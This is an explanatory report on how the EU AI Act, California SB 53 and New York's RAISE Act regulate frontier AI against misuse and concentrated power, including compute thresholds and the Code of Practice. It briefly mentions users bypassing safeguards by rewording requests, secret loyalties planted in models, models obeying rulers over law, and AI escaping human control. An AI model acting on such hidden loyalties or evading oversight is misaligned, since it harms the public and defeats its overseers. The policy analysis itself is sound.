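# Regulating frontier AI against misuse and concentrated power

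## Misuse, concentrated power and the bodies that can act on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments worry about misuse, where a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also worry about power concentration, where control over AI, or over what AI makes possible, gathers in so few hands that nobody else can check it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has placed legal duties on the companies that build such models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines.

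### What a frontier model is and who can build one

There is no fixed boundary between frontier models and other models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with European co-authors, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. That definition works for a report, but a law needs a criterion that a company's lawyers can check in advance. One common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

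A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The model's weights are the numbers that represent those strengths. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers to run them can use the model.

Developers set the weights by training. They collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data, then run the network on it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers reward the model for good answers and penalise it for bad ones, and they can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, they add the parts that turn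 the model into a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful questions or answers.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and also requires chips, data and engineers, so few companies try. Following the leaders is cheaper. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, and some researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it shortens the time during which only the company that first developed an ability has it.

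How people get access to a model matters as much to a regulator as how capable it is. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can watch for abuse, block an account, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. This helps researchers and firms that could not afford to train their own model, but the developer cannot recall the model, see what people do with it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Some developers choose restricted release, which gives a model only to selected organisations. Others limit a model to their own staff, which is called internal deployment.

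Safeguards on hosted models have improved but still sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

### Misuse in practice

Misuse requires intent. A model that outputs a made-up drug dosage, or an AI agent that its operator can no longer control, can do serious damage. But nobody intended that damage, and the remedies differ from those for misuse.

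Cyberattacks are the most visible cases, and one hit the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reported that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October 2026, that the intruders used a publicly available AI tool, and that several applications went offline. By mid-November, investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. The attack reportedly interfered with payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026).

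Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), but it found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency attributed the low price largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers pair with cheap open models or with access to hosted models from illegal resellers. These two sources of models call for different responses, because a developer can cut off a reseller it detects but can do nothing about a copy of an open model on someone else's computer.

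Unlike cyber misuse, biological misuse of AI has caused little observed harm, but its consequences could be far worse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Developing such weapons takes materials as well as information, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back. Regulators can learn about cyber misuse from a steady stream of incidents, but they have to decide how to regulate biological misuse before any incidents occur. They risk imposing useless rules if they act early and being too late if they wait.

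### Three forms of power concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. They call AI-driven concentration extreme when three conditions are all met: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Regulators will mostly meet cases that fall short of this definition. It helps to sort those cases by who holds control, because the remedies hardly overlap.

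**A few firms dominate a market.** This is the best-measured form of concentrated power. Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Such firms can dictate terms to the businesses and governments that depend on them. Still, having a large share of the chip market is far from having political control, and no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's output.

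**A few people inside a firm control its models.** Even when a company has plenty of competitors, a handful of executives can control its most capable system. Until now, those executives have needed many other people to run the company. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run. Employees can object, resign or talk to a journalist, and boards can remove a chief executive. These checks weaken if AI systems do the work and obey whoever controls them. The insiders might also give a model a secret loyalty, which is hidden behaviour that makes it serve one person or group while it appears to work normally for everyone else. Splitting such a company in two would not help much, because each half would still have a handful of executives in control.

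**A government uses AI to escape the checks on it.** Courts, legislatures and elections restrain governments, and so does rulers' need for soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse an unlawful order. AI could do some of these people's work. It could make surveillance of a whole population affordable, and a military system trained to obey a head of state instead of the law could make a coup possible. Regulation can add to this risk because the regulator is part of the state. Giving a ministry the power to inspect or seize a company's models may protect the public from the company but leave the public more exposed to the ministry.

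The case for worrying about the insider and government forms rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, historical comparisons and hypothetical scenarios. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but acknowledges that its scope is highly uncertain. Power might stay spread out by default, for instance if strong competition keeps good models in many hands, or if reaching the frontier becomes cheaper and more companies do it.

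### Too many hands, or too few

Misuse is a problem of too many people having a capability. Suppose a model gives real help with a destructive attack and a million people can use it without restriction. Even if nearly all of them behave well, one attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. The natural response is to reduce the number of people who have the capability by withholding the weights, checking who customers are and refusing certain requests.

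If a single company or agency holds an AI capability that nobody else can match, outsiders may be unable to resist its use, or even to notice it. The natural response to this concentration of power is to give more people control over such capabilities, by helping rivals, opening access or dividing authority among people who can block one another.

Publishing a model's weights both spreads power and makes misuse easier, because universities, small firms and extortion gangs no longer depend on a large supplier. A rule that confines dangerous models to a few vetted companies may therefore reduce misuse but concentrate power further. One objection that 80,000 Hours lists to its own position is that concentrated power might lower other risks from AI.

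Misuse and concentrated power can also involve the same person. An executive who secretly turns the company's model against the public is misusing it, but filters designed to stop customers will not stop someone who can switch them off.

### The terms of EU law

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the company responsible for a model is its "provider". The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. This is usually the developer. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from AI systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface and other components.

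Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition has several parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes these above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same two words for something else, the effects of widespread AI use on matters such as jobs and human autonomy.)

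The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of risks: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The list readily covers misuse but does not name power concentration. To act on power concentration under these provisions, a regulator would have to argue that it endangers fundamental rights or harms society as a whole.

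Most of the duties begin when a model is "placed on the market", which means the first time a provider makes it available in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the law's articles, mentions software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. A Californian company that opens its API to customers in Lyon has placed its model on the EU market even if the weights never leave the United States.

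A model that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release falls outside the definition. Other internal use is less clear-cut. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The uncertainty matters especially for concentrated power, because insiders could most easily use a model for their own ends if nobody else had access to it.

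### Which bodies can bind a company

The EU AI Act's *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The Office is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has more than 125 staff and can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and apply sanctions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

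National authorities in the member states can also bind companies, but mostly over AI systems, meaning the finished products. To get action on an underlying model, they can ask the Commission to use its powers. Many states were slow to set up their own arrangements. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

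Elsewhere, the bodies that test models are often not the ones that can give companies orders. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with developers but cannot order a company to change one. Under older laws, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and the Commerce Department can impose export controls. California and New York have passed laws that place duties on large frontier developers. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and several ministries can impose binding rules on companies, including security assessments for many AI services before public release. The UK's AI Security Institute has considerable technical expertise but cannot compel companies to act.

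International bodies such as the United Nations, the G7 and the G20 cannot bind companies. They can produce commitments between states, which each state then has to turn into law, but there is no global agreement on frontier AI yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU was still pressing for one in all three forums in November 2026.

Regulators can also have legal authority but lack the means to use it. The World Internet Conference used public information up to August 2026 to compare 24 countries. It found that most were relatively well supplied with institutions but weaker at evaluating models, verifying compliance and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

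## Deciding which models and companies the rules cover

Legislators have defined which models and companies a regulator has authority over in four ways: by the compute used to train a model, by the abilities the model shows in tests, by the size of the company that built it, or by letting the regulator choose models individually. Most laws combine two or more of these.

### Four ways to draw the line

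Training compute became the usual starting point because developers can estimate it before training begins, from how many chips they plan to use and for how long. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it as an inexpensive first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise warns against treating a threshold as an end in itself, and recommends including a way to update it.

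Measured capability is closer than training compute to what a regulator cares about. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, it hardly matters how much computation was used to train it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company might learn only at the end of training that heavy duties apply. Test results also depend on which tests the examiners choose and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities.

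One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve but cautioning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do.

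Regulators can easily check a company's size from its accounts, and a size test spares start-ups. But size is a poor guide to how capable a particular model is, because a laboratory funded by investors may have a frontier model and almost no revenue.

With case-by-case designation, the regulator weighs the evidence on one model and decides whether the rules cover it. This allows the regulator to include a model that no formula would have covered. But it takes staff and time, companies cannot tell in advance whether the rules will apply to them, and a government could use its discretion to pressure a company it dislikes.

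### The European presumption and the Californian cut-off

EU law classifies models by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. The 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51 of the AI Act is based on cumulative training compute, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Since a company normally knows its compute budget before a training run starts, the deadline can pass months before the model is finished.

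When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. An obvious example would be a model that used a great deal of compute but still performs poorly. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the heavier duties apply.

Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, the compute used to train it, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its users. The Act presumes a high impact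 on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

The Commission can designate a model only if it knows the model exists, and providers below the threshold have no duty to notify it. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation, including training compute, ready for the AI Office. The Act exempts free and open-source models from that duty unless they have systemic risk. The Office therefore has the least documentation on cheap, capable open models, which it may most need to designate.

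California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses a fixed compute threshold instead. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a *large* frontier developer and has heavier duties. A company can work out its status from its compute and revenue figures, but has no way to rebut it. State officials cannot designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, even if they are worried about it.

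The revenue test came out of bargaining. A California State Assembly committee first added a $100 million test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and a later Assembly analysis lists a higher figure among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers knew this left a gap, and acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation.

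New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's early decisions, including which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### Why a compute threshold erodes

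Engineers estimate the compute of a pre-training run with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training algorithm calculates corrections to the weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count in the calculation.

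For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. EU law presumes that this model has systemic risk, but California's SB 53 doesn't cover it because its training compute is only about a quarter of the state's cut-off.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much compute a year later. At that rate, a developer who wanted to match the example model after a year would need about 2.4 × 10^25 ÷ 6 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

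At that rate, the example is under the European threshold after about six months, and the compute needed for a given ability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months. These times are rough because the sixfold figure is an average and progress is uneven. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, that tenfold drop would take just over two years, which is still quick by the standards of legislation.

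The count itself can also be disputed. The EU's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, covers two ways to measure training compute, one based on parameters and one on hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. For instance, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would finish training the example model in about 35 days. An inspector could compare these figures with the company's cloud invoices.

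Whichever method a regulator uses to measure training compute, somebody has to decide which compute to count. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from a stronger one, so its own training run may be tiny even though it depends on the compute used to train the stronger model. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main pre-training run, because capability follows that compute most predictably and the total doesn't need recounting after every round of fine-tuning. The EU and California both count more than that. Counting more leaves developers less room to avoid the count by shifting work into later stages of training, but it also makes two companies less likely to calculate the total in the same way.

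*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that such ambiguities can become loopholes. It proposes seven accounting principles meant to limit gaming, keep counts consistent between companies and avoid discouraging precautions. For example, if the compute for safety training counts towards the total, a company just under the threshold has a reason to do less safety training.

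### Anthropic's disclosure and the argument over 10^25

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders could only guess how far this erosion had gone. Anthropic disclosed some of this information on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

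On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 cut-off on its own can miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said reliance on that number had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

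"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. According to the thread, McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, so they aren't low because later stages of training were left out. A single model above that threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but the duties that attach to individual models would not apply to the ones below it.

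Legislators who chose the 10^26 threshold in 2025 had some reason to expect that models would soon exceed it. In March of that year, Willison (2025) posted a note in which a writer relayed a message from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most new Claude models were still below the threshold.

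Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help for a while, since by the arithmetic above, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October that he had warned that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and would burden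 smaller developers and favor richer ones. Anthropic's figures weaken his point about the distance, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold, but they don't address his concern about how many companies and models it would eventually cover.

### How many models a threshold will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They got that rate by averaging another researcher's forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth of training compute (6.3-fold), giving the forecast three times as much weight. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

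Last, Kumar and Manning divided the training share among models of different sizes, using a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In the database's entries for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest consistently used about 90% of the compute. The result depends heavily on the size of the largest run, so they let that run's share vary between about 5% and 50% of the year's training compute and ran their whole model 1,000 times.

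| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only models released that year.

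As a check, they ran the model for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years and some of the intervals were very wide. The interval for 2023 ran from 36 to 128 AI models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with 54 in the database.

The database also leaves out obscure models, which makes the medians too low. But it relies on outside estimates of training compute, and if those are too high, as Anthropic maintains, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the forecast implies.

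The number of companies with duties can also differ from the number of models. One developer may release several models, and some models never reach the European market. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for this at one third of the compute used for the original model.

Even the low end of the forecast, 103 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, would be a heavy load for an office the size of the AI Office. The growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering the same abilities.

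Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would add about 15 models a year, which a regulator can plan for. Such a threshold makes sense for concentrated power, because someone who controls a model that nobody else can match gains power from the lead. The risk of misuse, however, depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, but by then a similar new model would be too far behind the frontier for the threshold to cover it.

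Both laws provide for revision. The Commission can change the EU number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to change it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them.

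### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that apply to the large companies developing frontier AI, whatever the size of any one model. They suggest that the rules take effect when a company's yearly spending on AI research and development reaches a threshold, possibly $1 billion.

They argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse proxy, since developers now gain a lot from reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. They also think that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its weights, what its staff do with unreleased systems and whether employees can raise concerns. It would be odd to assess these separately for each model, and governments already supervise banks and insurers as institutions.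 A high spending threshold also exempts small companies, however cheap compute becomes.

The main weakness of the rules is that they can miss a cheaper model with the same ability as one they cover. In the worked example, the company that builds the model in the first year spends billions, and the rules cover it. A year later, a company that spends $50 million a year reproduces the same ability with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and no rule applies to it, although its model is just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A 10^25 threshold would miss it too. Small training runs can already yield strong models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The open-weight model rivalled the leading models of its day on many benchmarks.

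The proposal does much better against concentrated power. The people best placed to use a frontier model for their own ends work at the companies that spend the most, and a company-wide duty would apply even to models that are never released. Such a company would stay in scope as long as it keeps spending, even if algorithms improve.

However, spending can be as hard to measure as compute. A company can move research into an affiliate, and a conglomerate has to decide which of its engineers count as AI researchers. Casper and colleagues wrote their accounting principles for development cost as well as compute because laws have begun to rely on both.

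Which companies a law covers also depends on how it combines the tests. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, has a similar structure. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as applying to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Requiring companies to pass both tests keeps the number covered small, but it leaves out a small company with a dangerous model. Requiring only one would cover that company if its model passed the compute test, and would also cover rich companies whose models fall below the compute threshold.

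It would be better to give different duties different triggers. Rules about security, internal use and whistleblowers could depend on the size of the company, and rules about release could depend on the model. A small developer would then have to test a dangerous model before publishing it, but wouldn't need a large compliance department. Compute alone could not trigger the release rules, because it quickly becomes a less reliable measure of capability. The regulator would also need capability tests or a power to designate models, like the Commission's.

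### Signs of a badly set line

An incident that the law doesn't cover may be the first sign that a threshold is too high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Such a gap can arise because a model falls below the 10^26 threshold, or because an event isn't on SB 53's list of reportable incidents, which includes loss of control over a frontier model only if someone dies or is injured. Lowering the threshold would not close the second kind of gap.

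A regulator can test whether its compute threshold still works without waiting for an incident. It can compare the models it supervises with an independent ranking of capabilities. If models outside the rules rank above many of those inside, the threshold no longer tracks capability. The regulator can also look at the sizes of training runs. A cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with hardly any just above 10^25, would suggest that developers are shrinking their runs, or underreporting them, to avoid the rules.

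If the threshold is too low, the regulator's files will show it. The Commission will receive notifications about models that few people consider dangerous and accept one rebuttal after another, and its staff will spend their time on routine cases instead of the strongest models. Small companies may also begin to stop their training runs early to stay below the threshold.

Most of these checks need figures on models below the compute threshold, which companies have the least obligation to report. California's legislature chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in September 2025. The public learned 15 months later that most new Claude models fell below it, and only because Anthropic chose to disclose this. If every developer with a model above, say, 10^24 FLOP filed a short yearly report on its compute and benchmark results, regulators would get this information routinely.

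## Setting duties for developers

A law can place two kinds of duty on developers. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish what it does about risk. A risk-reduction duty requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and to withhold the model if it can't. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. The EU requires some disclosure and also requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce risk.

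A company that honestly reports poor safeguards against hackers has complied with a disclosure duty, and it is up to customers, journalists and investors to react. Under a risk-reduction duty, the same report is evidence that the company is breaking the law. A disclosure duty is much easier to supervise, though, because officials can check whether a company has published a document without judging whether its model is safe.

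### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic version includes the release date, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.

Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a "frontier AI framework". It describes how the company approaches ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.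 It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

SB 53 goes beyond publication in one respect by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Developers still choose what to promise, and the requirement gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

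New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's SB 53. For example, it replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with SB 53's revenue test, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

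The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten matters as California's law, almost word for word. But New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them, while California only requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. The stricter wording may make a vague framework harder to defend.

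New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state can see from this list who profits from a frontier model, but not which executives can change how the model behaves.

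### Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

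*Article 55* adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with both articles, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

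Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can meet their duties. Independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand stakeholders (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

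Signing the Code is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires a provider that doesn't sign to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Even for a provider that signs, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code.

### The Code's safety and security chapter, step by step

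Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must first write a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model's release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

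**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
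- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks from its model. For each one it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and forecasts, and tests the model. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate". Testers must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, because a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model.

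**Setting acceptance criteria.** For each of the four listed risks, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

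**Adding safeguards.** If the risks are not acceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or initially giving access only to vetted users. It doesn't require any particular safeguard, but those the company uses must withstand attempts to bypass them.

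**Securing the weights.** The company decides which attackers it needs to keep out, but they must include insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. The security duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

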